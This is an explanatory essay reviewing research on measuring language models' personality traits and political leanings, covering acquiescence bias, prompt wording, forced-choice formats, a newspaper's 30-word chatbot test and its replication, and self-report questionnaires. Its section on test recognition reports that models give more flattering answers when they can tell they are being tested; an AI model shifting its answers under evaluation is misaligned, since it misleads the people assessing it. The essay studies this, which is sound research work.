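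The bias also goes both ways, with some models favouring high numbers and others low ones. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues found that chatbots agreed with opposite items on a 50-item Big Five test. Their measure, "agree bias", is twice the b in the formula above. It was 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and 0.6 for GPT-4, while people averaged close to zero. GPT-4 was still within the human range, though higher than 89% of the people in the sample. The researchers suggested that post-training might be the cause, because the people who rate a model's answers may prefer to be agreed with. But a habit of agreeing should push every model towards "yes", and the newer data don't show that.

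Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for the human tendency to say yes and didn't find it either. His questions about legal texts each had two possible answers, for example whether a sentence is a definition, and he worded each question in several ways. Of 3,394 questions in English, GPT-4o chose the second of two named options 1,265 times. When Braun turned the first option into a yes-or-no question, GPT-4o said "no", which is equivalent to choosing the second option, 2,145 times.

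Judging by Braun's counts, all five models seem to have leaned towards rejecting whichever option a question in English asked about, whether that meant saying "yes" or "no". GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times when both options were named. When asked whether it disagreed with the first option, it accepted that option, by answering "no", only 1,476 times. The other four models show the same kind of drop. Braun instead concludes that the models favour the word "no" itself, because they also seemed to say it too often when asked whether they disagreed. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

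### Why consistent answers can mislead

Researchers who believe that models have measurable personalities often point out that the answers hang together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from the number of items, n, and the average correlation between them, r:

α = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

Meyer and colleagues found that models' answers had an average correlation of 0.61 between items on instruments with no or almost no reverse-keyed items, where alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. Ten items with that average correlation have an alpha of 0.94, which most psychologists would be happy with.

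This part of the study added 24 risk instruments, which 1,507 people had taken in an earlier project. Some are questionnaires and others are tasks, such as choosing between two lotteries. Reverse-keying works for the tasks as well. If the riskier lottery is always option B, a model that always picks B looks risk-seeking. If the riskier lottery is option A half of the time, the same model looks neither risk-seeking nor cautious.

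Across the 29 instruments, the models' answers became less consistent as the share of reverse-keyed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was about zero, and on one task alpha fell to −0.52. People's answers also became somewhat less consistent (a correlation of −0.41), but their consistency stayed well above zero on balanced instruments.

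The model of an answer given above predicts this result. Once the reverse-keyed items have been rescored, a forward item measures θ + b and a reverse item measures θ − b. Bias therefore raises the covariance across AI models between two items of the same kind and lowers it between two items of opposite kinds. On a long test where a proportion p of the items is reverse-keyed, bias adds about (1 − 2p)² × V(b) to the average covariance between items. This equals V(b) when no items are reversed, a quarter of V(b) when 25% are, and zero when half are. Any consistency that remains on a balanced test should therefore come from the trait, and the AI models showed almost none.

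Meyer and colleagues repeated the test in ten set-ups, for instance with earlier items visible, with the options in reverse order, or with the answer read from the model's probabilities. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95, so the pattern is unlikely to come from one particular prompt. It also doesn't come from language models mishandling the word "not", as they sometimes do. When the researchers dropped the reverse-keyed personality items that contained a negation, the correlations between forward and reverse averages hardly changed.

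Sühr and colleagues had seen a version of this problem in the older models they tested. Llama 2, role-playing a range of personas with its earlier answers in view, reached an average alpha of 0.94 on the BFI-2, higher than the human sample's 0.87, even though its answers lacked the five-trait structure. A steady result over repeated runs, like the small spread Rozado reported for political tests, does little to rule out bias either. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias is fairly stable from one scale to the next within an inventory, so a biased model can give the same misleading score every time.

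### What the 81–90% leaves open

The bias share describes how models differ from each other. Suppose three models all have a real Agreeableness of 4.0, with biases of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. The trait doesn't vary, so bias explains 100% of the differences between their scores. Yet all three models are agreeable, and a balanced test would give each of them a 4.0.

So the bias share can be high when all the models share a strong leaning, and that leaning could even be the cause. If developers all train their assistants towards the same polite and helpful character, the models differ less in the trait and the bias share rises, although no model has become more biased. People vary a lot in how agreeable they are, which helps keep the human share low.

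In this data, most models had trait estimates near the midpoint on each of the Big Five, which doesn't suggest a strong common personality. But most of the 56 models are open-weight models that few members of the public talk to, so the result is weaker evidence about the few proprietary assistants that people do use.

The evidence is even weaker for politics, because Meyer and colleagues tested no political questionnaires. Rozado and The Economist mainly report that nearly all models lean the same way, and a breakdown of the differences between models can't refute that. A tester could apply the same two formulas to a political quiz by separately averaging the propositions where agreement counts as left-wing and those where it counts as right-wing. A bias towards agreeing moves the score only if one group outweighs the other. If some models tend to agree with political propositions and others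 to disagree, as happened with the personality items, an unbalanced quiz should push some models to the left and others to the right. Bias alone would then be unlikely to explain why two dozen models land on the same side, unless the popular chatbots happen to be biased in the same direction.

I think Meyer and colleagues go a bit far when they say the profiles are not a property of the models themselves.

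 A stable preference for high numbers is a property of a model. It just isn't extraversion.

Models also differ in ways that bias doesn't explain. Wulff also worked on *Machine individuality* (2026), in which models rated words on 14 dimensions, such as morality and pleasantness. The analysis splits the ratings into what all the models agree on, each model's bias towards high or low ratings, and each model's own reactions to particular words. Those individual reactions made up between 4.8 and 34.0% of the variation, depending on the dimension. They aren't evidence of personality, because the models were rating words rather than describing themselves. But the method separates what the models share from their bias, which is also necessary in studies of political leaning.

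### Labels, order and instructions

Besides its statements, a quiz has option labels, an order of options and instructions, and any of these can change the answers. The early evidence for this comes from models that are now well out of date.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey. They measured "A-bias", which is how far a model's probability of picking the option labelled A, averaged over all orders of the answers, exceeds chance. Every model had a substantial A-bias. It was about as large in post-trained models as in base models, so post-training doesn't seem to have created it. Once the researchers averaged over the orders, the base models' answers were close to an even split between the options. GPT-4's answers were closer to an even split than to the US population's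 answers on 19 of the 25 questions.

Some of those questions are about the respondent's sex or health insurance, and an even split is a reasonable answer from a model that has neither. The more worrying result is that in opinion surveys, the models seemed to "represent" best whichever groups were most evenly divided. A model that answers at random will resemble a divided group more than a united one, so a headline about whose opinions a chatbot shares may instead reflect which group disagrees most internally.

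In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) gave ChatGPT the same 300 personality items using prompt templates from three earlier studies. ChatGPT's Openness score was 4.48 with lettered options and 2.57 when the prompt asked for a number from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). Its Neuroticism score fell from 4.27 to 2.52, and its scores on the other three traits also fell. The researchers also reversed the order of the options or the direction of the scale. ChatGPT's scores differed by a statistically significant amount in 29 of 30 comparisons between prompts, compared with 19 for the largest Llama 2 model.

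Adding a space after a colon in the prompt made the model Falcon-7B go from always giving a valid answer to never giving one, according to *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The paper compared 15 models on 693 questions. Most gave fairly stable answers when the options changed order or when "yes" and "no" became "true" and "false", but a model that answers yes to everything would also pass both checks. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the statement, 10 of the 15 models reversed their answers at about chance level or worse. Only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Flan-T5-XL did reasonably well on all the checks.

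These experiments showed that format matters, but not how much it matters compared with what the tester wants to measure. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager and three colleagues measured both on the same scale. They gave 13 models five different personas, such as a 28-year-old who loves street photography and puts off looking at her finances. They also wrote or collected five versions each of the persona's wording, the instructions, the item's wording and the option symbols (such as 1–5, A–E or I–V). Combining all of these gives 3,125 prompts per item.

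For each prompt, the researchers recorded the probabilities of the five answers. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities as the amount of probability that has to move to turn one set into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. If half of the probability moves from 3 to 4, for example, the distance is 0.5. With the persona held constant, prompts meant to be equivalent differed on average by about 0.5 to 1.05 steps on a 44-item Big Five inventory, depending on the model. In most models, changing the instructions and the option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the item or the persona did.

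To compare format with persona, Schwager and colleagues took the variation explained by the four kinds of rewording and the persona together, and calculated what share of it came from the rewording. For many items this share was above 50%, which means that changes that should be irrelevant had a bigger effect than swapping one persona for another. The persona mattered more in the larger models, but even at 14 billion parameters some items stayed above 50%.

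The figures were worse on a questionnaire about narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, where the typical share was 80 to 100% for most of the models. This is partly a result of the design, since a description of someone's hobbies contains little about how manipulative they are and the persona therefore had little chance to affect those answers. The instructions also aren't perfectly equivalent, because only one includes a direction to answer in a way that matches the description.

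All 13 models were small and open-weight, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and they were playing characters. The experiment therefore can't show how much the instructions would change the scores of a large commercial assistant that answers as itself. It also had no human comparison group. But the results do give a good reason to distrust comparisons between studies that used different templates, at least for small models.

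Schwager and colleagues suggest averaging the answers over all the versions of the prompt so that the effects of format cancel out, though they haven't tested whether the averages predict real people's answers. Averaging wouldn't remove the kind of bias that Meyer and colleagues measured, because none of the versions reverses an item or the direction of the scale. A model biased towards high numbers would show that bias in all 3,125 prompts. Meyer and colleagues propose reversing the scale on half of the items in a test, which would be much less work than writing new reverse-keyed statements. Nobody had tried this on language models when they wrote. They did try reversing the scale on every item at once, but it didn't help.

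## Do forced choices and short answers create the leaning?

Shuffling the options and averaging over prompts can cancel out some effects of layout. But most political tests also require the model to take a side and keep its answer short, and averaging removes neither requirement. An assistant that would otherwise write four balanced paragraphs about taxing the rich has to reply "agree" or "disagree", or make its case in a sentence or two. These requirements could create the leaning that testers report.

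Röttger and colleagues tested this possibility in 2024, and later work builds on their study. Newer models have replaced the ten they used, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the numbers don't describe current chatbots. The experiments are still useful because they change one constraint at a time.

### What models do when they may decline

By February 2024, twelve papers had given the Political Compass to a language model, and ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers. One paper described this as giving the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". Only three of the twelve checked whether changing the prompt changed the result. In one of those three, GPT-3.5 looked much more centrist when the testers negated the propositions, though it stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart.

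Röttger and colleagues first showed each model the 62 propositions and the four options without telling it to choose. They counted an answer as valid if it picked exactly one option. Three of the four GPT versions gave no valid answers, and the fourth gave one. The three sizes of Llama 2 gave valid answers to between 6.5% and 45.2% of the propositions. Even the most compliant model, a version of the small open model Mistral 7B, reached only 75.8%.

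The researchers then read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95% of them the model stressed that it couldn't have or express an opinion, but it refused to say anything in only 6%. It argued for both sides in 63% and for one side in 22%. A model that disclaims all opinions and then argues one side gives some evidence of a leaning, but the quiz can't score it.

Next they added increasingly forceful instructions, from "Only answer with the label" to a plea that ends "or I will lose my job and my grandmother will die". GPT-4 almost never chose an option, while GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time. Llama 2 followed the plain instructions but stopped answering once the prompt mentioned terrible consequences. The compliant version of Mistral always chose one. So the forcing prompt partly determines which models, and which of their answers, appear on the chart.

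A forced answer is informative if it stays the same under different kinds of pressure. If a civil servant who never discusses politics at work named the same party every time they were pressed, we would learn something from that. Röttger and colleagues therefore seem to go a little too far in arguing that the side a model picks doesn't justify conclusions about the model if a tester had to force the choice. Rozado's scores hardly changed without his closing instruction, which is limited evidence of this kind of stability.

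### How far a rewording moves the score

To check for stability, Röttger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and the compliant Mistral model the propositions with ten introductions that mean the same thing, such as asking for the model's "opinion", its "view" or how it "perceives" the proposition. They kept the options and the forcing prompt the same.

Mistral's economic and social scores moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5), and GPT-3.5's moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Both are moves of about three points on a chart that is 20 points wide. Each is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass website's own chart for the 2020 election, but this is less dramatic than it sounds because the website places the two men less than three points apart. In Rozado's survey, the average model scored −3.69 on the economic axis. Changing a verb moved Mistral's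 economic score by 2.4 points, about two-thirds of that average.

Across the ten wordings, Mistral contradicted itself on 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". These framing effects make the exact coordinates close to meaningless. But if wording alone determined the scores, they should have landed on both sides of the centre, and neither model left the left-libertarian quarter under any wording.

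### Essays instead of options

In their last experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the four options and asked the same two models to express their opinion in settings such as an opinion piece or a podcast. GPT-4 sorted the answers into "agree", "disagree" and "neither", and matched the human labels on 199 of 200 answers. The prompts still told the models to take a clear stance, so the experiment still forced a choice.

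GPT-3.5's majority answer switched from "agree" on the quiz to "disagree" in the essay on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral's did so on 23. Neither model's majority answer switched the other way. On economic propositions, 66.6% of GPT-3.5's changes and 70.0% of Mistral's were from a left-wing answer to a right-wing one. This does not necessarily mean that the multiple-choice format had made the models look more left-wing than they were.

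The one-way pattern may reflect a general tendency to disagree more in essays. Suppose a model agrees with eight of ten left-wing propositions about the economy and two of ten right-wing ones. If writing essays turns half of its agreements into disagreements, whatever the content, it loses four left-wing answers and one right-wing answer. Then 80% of the changes go from left to right, even though the essay format doesn't favour the right. Röttger and colleagues mention this tendency as a possible reason why answers were slightly more stable in essays. The shift could also have occurred because the quiz produced too much agreement to begin with.

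On the social axis, both models already leaned libertarian, and the essays moved them further that way (84.6% of the changes for GPT-3.5 and 69.2% for Mistral were in that direction). So the quiz format may have exaggerated the "left" in "left-libertarian" and understated the "libertarian". The essays weren't very consistent either. On 13 propositions, GPT-3.5 argued in favor in one setting and against in another, and Mistral did the same on 10.

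The researchers conclude that claims about a model's opinions should be "local", meaning limited to the setting in which the opinions were measured. They also acknowledge that the models held steady opinions on some propositions and picked from a range of opinions on others. A single pair of coordinates averages over both kinds of proposition.

### What happens without any demand for a stance

In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) removed the demand for a stance as well. They collected 156,240 responses to the Political Compass from six open models, all modest in size and compressed to save computing power. Each of the 420 prompts combined one of 21 descriptions of a person, such as "far right" or a nationality, with one of 20 instructions. Some instructions required the model to choose one of the four options and explain its choice, and others let it answer freely.

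Without a persona, Meta's Llama 3 mostly agreed with the propositions when it had to choose. In free text, it disagreed, stayed neutral or refused more often. This matches the pattern in the essays by 2024's older models, except that here the model could also stay neutral.

To measure the gap between formats, Wright and colleagues calculated how often a model agreed (a), disagreed (d) or did neither (n) on each proposition, and compared the open answers (o) with the closed ones (c):

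distance = ½ (|aₒ − a꜀| + |dₒ − d꜀| + |nₒ − n꜀|)

Suppose a model agrees in 80% of its closed answers and disagrees in 20%, while in free text it agrees in 30%, disagrees in 40% and does neither in 30%. The distance is ½ (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.5, so half of the answers in one format would have to change category for the two formats to match.

In all six models, the distance between ticked answers and free text was much smaller for left-wing personas than for the others. Wright and colleagues take this as evidence that the models lean left by default, since a left-leaning model's free text would more easily match the answers it ticks as a left-wing character. This is plausible, but the training that developers use to prevent hateful or extreme text could also explain it. A model may tick "strongly agree" as a far-right character and then refuse to write the paragraph or tone it down. The model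 would then be treating left and right differently, but this wouldn't show which positions it takes by default on tax or trade.

Wright and colleagues also examined the arguments in the free-text answers. They sorted the answers by whether they supported or opposed each proposition, split them into sentences and grouped sentences with similar meanings. After removing groups that contained no argument, they had 584 "tropes", or recurring justifications, such as "Marijuana is less harmful than other legal substances and has medical benefits". On questions about social values, 32 tropes appeared in the answers of left-wing, right-wing, far-left and far-right characters alike. Because the researchers had already separated support from opposition, characters from opposite ends of politics must sometimes have argued for the same side in nearly the same words.

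This suggests that a persona changes which answer the model picks more than it changes the arguments the model draws on. But the tropes cover only about 4% of the sentences, and the method selects for repetition. A model could use the same tropes under every persona and still vary in the other 96% of its sentences.

### Thirty words

In 2026 The Washington Post asked six chatbots to give 30-word answers to political questions written by researchers. A reporter then scored whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, only right-leaning ones in 3% and both in 17%. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 were 43%, 0% and 57%. DeepSeek made only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers,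 and Gab's conservative chatbot Arya did so in 50%. Grok's one-sided answers were the most evenly split, with 40% of its answers left-only and 33% right-only. Google's Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

A critic of the Post's method repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and published the results and code with a forum post. The Post had put its rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's question. Besides the word limit, the rules required the model to write at a ninth-grade level (for readers of about 14), avoid the first person, not mention the prompt, and not give "the essay" a title. The critic removed the word limit, then the remaining instructions, and finally some of the questions.

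| Condition | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's test | 80% | 43% |
| Replication with the Post's instructions | similar | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, fringe questions left out | 15.8% | 0% |

The changes to the prompt account for most of the drop. They brought GPT-5.5 down from about 80% to 34.0% and Claude from 38.0% to 9.3% on the same questions. None of the instructions mentions politics. When the critic removed the instructions one at a time, the line about the essay's title seemed to matter more than the reading level, but the difference was within the margin of error. If the effect is real, it may be because the word "essay" suggests arguing for one side.

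For the last row, the critic removed some questions and left the answers unchanged. He kept only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excluded, for instance, a question about whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The percentages are consistent with five answers per question, with 30 questions before the cut and 19 after it. If those counts are right, GPT-5.5 gave 51 left-only answers out of 150 before the cut and 15 out of 95 after it. The other 36 were among its 55 answers to the excluded questions, or 65% of them. All 14 of Claude's left-only answers were to excluded questions.

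The cut makes sense because most Republicans don't want wars of conquest, so an answer that only argues against them isn't partisan. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* raises a related worry, that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. But the 30% threshold is a judgement call, and the critic made it after the Post's results were public. It is wrong to quote the whole fall from 80% to 15.8% as the effect of the Post's prompt, because the prompt accounts only for the fall to 34.0% and the cut accounts for the rest.

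The replication also has weaknesses. One person did it, and it wasn't peer reviewed. Two newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, scored the answers of older models from the same two companies. On the Post's original answers, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the reporter's labels in 178 of 180 cases, so the lower numbers probably don't come from the change of judge. However, the replication used only 19 questions, and five answers to the same question are far from independent. GPT-5.5's final 15.8% could come from just three questions on which it was one-sided every time.

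### Answers that give both sides and still lean

The Post's method would record perfect balance for a model that listed the arguments for and against the death penalty, treated both sides fairly, and recommended abolition every time. The method also rewards some odd behaviour. According to The Decoder, Gemini was the only chatbot to offer an argument for conquering new territory, which was that it could strengthen the American economy. This counted towards its score of 93%, although a user might reasonably prefer a chatbot that rejected the idea.

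The critic accepted that presenting both sides isn't the same as neutrality, and had the two judge models rescore the answers by stricter standards. On the questions that remained after the cut, without the Post's instructions, GPT-5.5 showed at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of its answers and failed to give right-leaning arguments proper consideration in only 21.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 leaned left to some degree in 29.5% of its answers and took right-leaning views seriously in all of them.

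The judges also scored each answer as a whole, including the quality of the evidence on each side and the final recommendation. They rated 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre, but only 10.5% solidly left-wing. They rated 81.1% of Claude's answers even-handed. These scores are more subjective than a count of arguments, and there are no reporter's labels to check them against, though the critic had the models check each other and he read a random sample himself.

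With the changed prompt, ChatGPT's model no longer refused most requests to present conservative arguments, but it still leaned left, though less strongly. Claude's leaning is weak enough that whether it appears at all depends on the scoring method.

People who read longer answers also notice a leaning. A team from Stanford and Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 models and tried to get answers close to what typical users see. More than 10,000 Americans then rated the slant. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, the raters saw nearly all of the models' answers as left-leaning. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that Democrats and Republicans agreed on this, and that they rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the most neutral. The Post's test also put these two companies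 at the two ends, though it used newer models and a very different method. Readers can mistake an accurate but unwelcome fact for slant, so these ratings don't establish that the answers were unfair. But given these ratings, forced choices and a 30-word limit probably don't explain the whole leaning.

### Revealing a tendency or removing the room to correct it

There are two main explanations of how a constraint affects a model that already leans one way. On one view, training has taught the model to cover its preference with balanced language, and the constraint reveals the preference. On the other, the balancing is part of how the model reaches its position. A person may have a gut reaction to rent control, think of the objections, and reach a different view. Stopping them after the first sentence records the gut reaction, which isn't more sincere than the view they would have reached.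 The critic favours the second explanation, arguing that the Post's prompt made it harder for models to correct their mild centre-left inclinations.

Short answers exaggerate a model's leaning. Suppose a model finds the left-leaning argument slightly better on nearly every question, say 55 to 45. In a long answer, it can present both arguments and lean a little. If it has room for only one and picks the better one, it will give only the left-leaning argument nearly every time. The share of one-sided answers therefore measures how often a model leans in a direction, but is a poor measure of how far.

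The replication fits this reasonably well. GPT-5.5 was one-sided in about 80% of its short answers and leaned left in 72.6% of its longer ones, usually mildly. Claude's figures were 38.0% and 29.5%. The question sets and scoring methods differ, so the resemblance could be a coincidence. A better test would compare short and long answers to the same questions. If the constraint brings out an existing tendency, the questions that get one-sided 30-word answers should also get long answers that lean the same way. If the short format creates the one-sidedness by itself, there should be little connection between the two.

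Gemini fit a short argument for each side into 93% of its answers, so the 30-word limit can't force a model to be one-sided. The limit does require models to leave things out, and they had evidently learned different priorities about what to keep. A tester could check whether lack of space explains the one-sided answers by keeping the limit and asking for the best argument on each side. If GPT-5.5 then does as well as Gemini, the limit wasn't what kept its earlier answers from being balanced.

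Polarization Research Lab found that instructing models to be neutral significantly reduced the left-leaning slant that readers perceived, particularly for Republican readers. Anthropic rewards Claude in training for traits related to even-handedness, adds instructions about it to its own app's system prompt, and says that a system prompt can change the answers substantially. The replication removed the system prompt, so its Claude answers presumably lacked those instructions, and users of Anthropic's app may see more balanced answers.

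A tester could find out whether the correction happens in the model's reasoning or only in the visible text by letting a model reason at length in private and then answer in 30 words. If the short answers become balanced, the model needed time to think, which the Post's format didn't allow. If they stay one-sided even after the model has written out the opposing case in its reasoning, lack of room to think can't explain the result, and it is more likely that the model prefers the side it chose. The tester would have to compare this with the same 30-word test without the reasoning, and also ask each question in a version that leans the other way, since a loaded question can produce a one-sided answer from a model with no leaning.

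## Do models give the answer they judge most acceptable?

Giving a model more room to answer doesn't help much when one answer plainly sounds better than the others. Few job applicants tell an employer that they are careless, and a chatbot rating itself on "Is dependable, steady" has little reason to disagree, however it behaves in use. Such an answer passes most of the checks on format, because a model that always picks the good-sounding option will pick it whatever the order and defend it in an essay.

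A model asked about itself may instead give the answer that seems good to say, and this can happen in several ways. For example, it may recognise a personality test and give the answers that make a respondent look good, a tendency psychologists call social desirability. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Allen Edwards described it in 1953 as a link between how desirable people judge a trait to be and how likely they are to claim it.

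A model may also take the item as a request for advice, which produces the recommendation default. The World Values Survey's statement about men and scarce jobs, for instance, is a claim about how things should be, and assistants spend much of their time giving advice. A model may also shift its answer from what is typical towards what is ideal, even when the question doesn't look like a test or a request for advice. If someone asks how much television people watch, it might give a figure skewed towards the healthy amount.

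These explanations predict different things. If the model is responding to signs of a test, its answers should become less flattering when the tester disguises the items. If it defaults to giving the answer it would recommend, disguising the items should make little difference, because its advice stays the same. If it tends to describe ideals, that tendency should also affect its answers about other people.

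The recommendation default is a smaller problem on political quizzes, since an opinion about what the government should do is already a recommendation. But an adviser may think it proper to give a stranger a milder view than their own. Rozado and Brookings asked models for the "most appropriate" option, wording that encourages the milder answer.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

A tester can make a personality test more or less obvious without changing a word of the items, by showing more or fewer of them at once. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes and opened a new conversation for each batch. These were GPT-4's average scores on the scale from 1 to 5:

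| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

All five traits moved in the direction people tend to prefer. The average shift was 1.2 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move an average person above about 88% of people. The other models' scores all moved the same way. Going from one item to ten shifted scores by 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. Newer and larger models tended to shift more.

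GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 also recognised a personality survey from five randomly chosen items more than 90% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5. But when a model gets more items at once, it can also see its earlier answers, which might influence its later ones. To rule this out, Salecha and colleagues showed GPT-4 a single item and told it that this was a Big Five survey. Its scores shifted about as much as they did with five items at once, which is the best evidence in the study that recognising the test affects the scores.

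The effect survived paraphrasing, shuffling and changes of temperature. It weakened only when the researchers reversed every item by adding negations, which reduced GPT-4's shift from 0.81 points on the standard questionnaire to 0.38. The negated wording itself probably caused the drop. If a growing tendency to agree had caused it, the standard questionnaire, which mixes positive and reversed items, should have produced a shift between 0.38 and the 0.76 found when every item was positive.

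The experiment shows that signs of a test change a model's answers, but not whether the one-item scores are more accurate than those from longer lists. GPT-4's one-item scores were close to the midpoint, and a model may choose the middle because a question about its social life doesn't apply to it. A longer list might instead lead it to answer as a character with a pleasant personality.

Some questionnaires include a lie scale, a set of claims that are too good to be true, which psychologists use to catch people who flatter themselves. These scales transfer badly to chatbots. The one used in *The Personality Trap* has six items. A classic example from another scale is "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". A person who ticks "true" is probably exaggerating, but the same answer could be accurate for a chatbot that apologises whenever a user corrects it.

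All the models in this experiment are old, and no one seems to have published a repeat with current commercial assistants. The trend across these models suggests that a repeat would find a larger effect, but developers have since changed how they train models a great deal.

### Questionnaires against replies to real queries

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025, later revised), Song, Choi and colleagues studied eight open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI. Each model took the 40- and 21-item versions of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire and two Big Five inventories, with 44 and 10 items. The researchers showed the options in both orders and averaged the results.

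They then looked at how each model would reply to ordinary users, using 104 real queries from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, with five possible replies to each. To find out which values a reply expresses, an earlier project had asked 681 people how similar the replies were to their own thinking and had given them the short questionnaires. A reply got the label "benevolence" if people who scored high on benevolence tended to identify with it (a correlation of at least 0.30).

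A model gives every possible reply a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Song and colleagues used the logarithm of this number and averaged it for each value or trait c:

score(c) = average over queries of [average over the replies labelled c of log P(reply | query)]

A value scores high if the model is relatively likely to produce the replies that express it. The researchers ranked the values by this score and by the questionnaire results, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

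The two value questionnaires agreed with each other (average ρ = 0.74), as did the two Big Five inventories (0.77). The questionnaires agreed much less with the replies, with averages of 0.31 and 0.28 for values and 0.26 and 0.11 for the Big Five.

On the 40-item questionnaire, for example, Alibaba's largest Qwen 3 model gave itself the lowest possible score for power, which ranked last of the ten values, while hedonism ranked fourth. In its replies, power rose to sixth and hedonism fell to last. Benevolence (concern for the people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone) ranked near the top by both methods. All eight models ranked power higher and hedonism lower in their replies than on the questionnaire. But most other values and traits moved up in some models and down in others, so a tester can't apply one standard correction to the questionnaire scores.

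The figures for single models are noisy. With only five traits, swapping two adjacent ranks lowers ρ from 1 to 0.9. Agreement between the replies and the 10-item inventory ranged across models from −0.80 to 0.90. But for the eight models together, the gap between the methods is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004 for values and 0.016 for traits).

The reply scores also depend on length. Each extra word makes a reply less probable, so a value whose replies happen to be long will score low in any model. When Song and colleagues corrected for length, agreement on values fell further, to −0.04 and −0.16. The gap remained, but the reply profile evidently depends a lot on how it is calculated. The fixed replies also aren't always what a model would write. For the two Gemma models from Google, even the most probable of the five fixed replies was typically less probable than all ten replies the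 model wrote itself. So the study is more useful for casting doubt on the questionnaires than for finding out what these models value.

Perhaps the questionnaires and the replies would disagree for anybody. Song and colleagues checked this with data from 559 of the human participants, working out the labels from four fifths of them and testing the labels on the rest. People did prefer replies that matched their own questionnaire profile. The correlations were tiny (0.060 for values and 0.034 for traits), but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001 for both). They understate the connection, because one person's rating of one reply is noisy. Still, when the link is this hard to detect in people, there is little reason to expect a model's two profiles to match closely.

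A fairer comparison is how consistently a model treats items about the same value or trait. On the questionnaires, its answers to such items are similar. Knowing which value an item belongs to explains 53% of the variation in a model's answers to the 40-item questionnaire, compared with 23% for random grouping. For traits in the 44-item inventory, the figures are 49% and 9%. In the replies, these labels explain no more than random grouping would. Human ratings of the same replies do group by value (8.4%, against 2.3% by chance), so the lack of grouping by value in the models' results is due to the models. For the Big Five, the human result wasn't statistically significant either, so the replies may be poor at revealing those traits.

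### Hiding what an item measures

Song and colleagues suggest that answers are consistent on a questionnaire and nowhere else because it is easy to tell which trait each questionnaire item measures. "Has a forgiving nature" obviously concerns agreeableness, while a query about whether to bring a girlfriend along to a weekly cinema trip with a friend concerns it less obviously.

Seven of the models judged whether each item measured a given value or trait. Their answers were scored with F1, which combines the share of true matches a model finds with the share of its claimed matches that are right. A perfect score is 1. The models averaged between 0.69 and 0.83 on the four questionnaires and 0.09 on the queries and replies.

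A model that can recognise a trait doesn't necessarily use that knowledge when it answers. To test whether models do, the researchers rewrote all 84 items of the two longer questionnaires to make the target less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the Big Five inventory, the share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24%, with declines in all eight models. On the values questionnaire, it fell only from 53% to 43%, with declines in five of the eight models. Agreement with the replies rose on both questionnaires.

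This is good evidence that obvious wording makes a model's personality look more coherent. But the new item is also narrower and more extreme than the old one, since someone can be talkative without outlasting everyone else in the room. People might answer such items less consistently too, but the researchers didn't test them on a human group. Some of the drop may therefore come from the new statements measuring something slightly different. The disguise also didn't remove all the consistency, as the remaining 24% is well above the 9% expected by chance. This may be because the models could still often name the trait.

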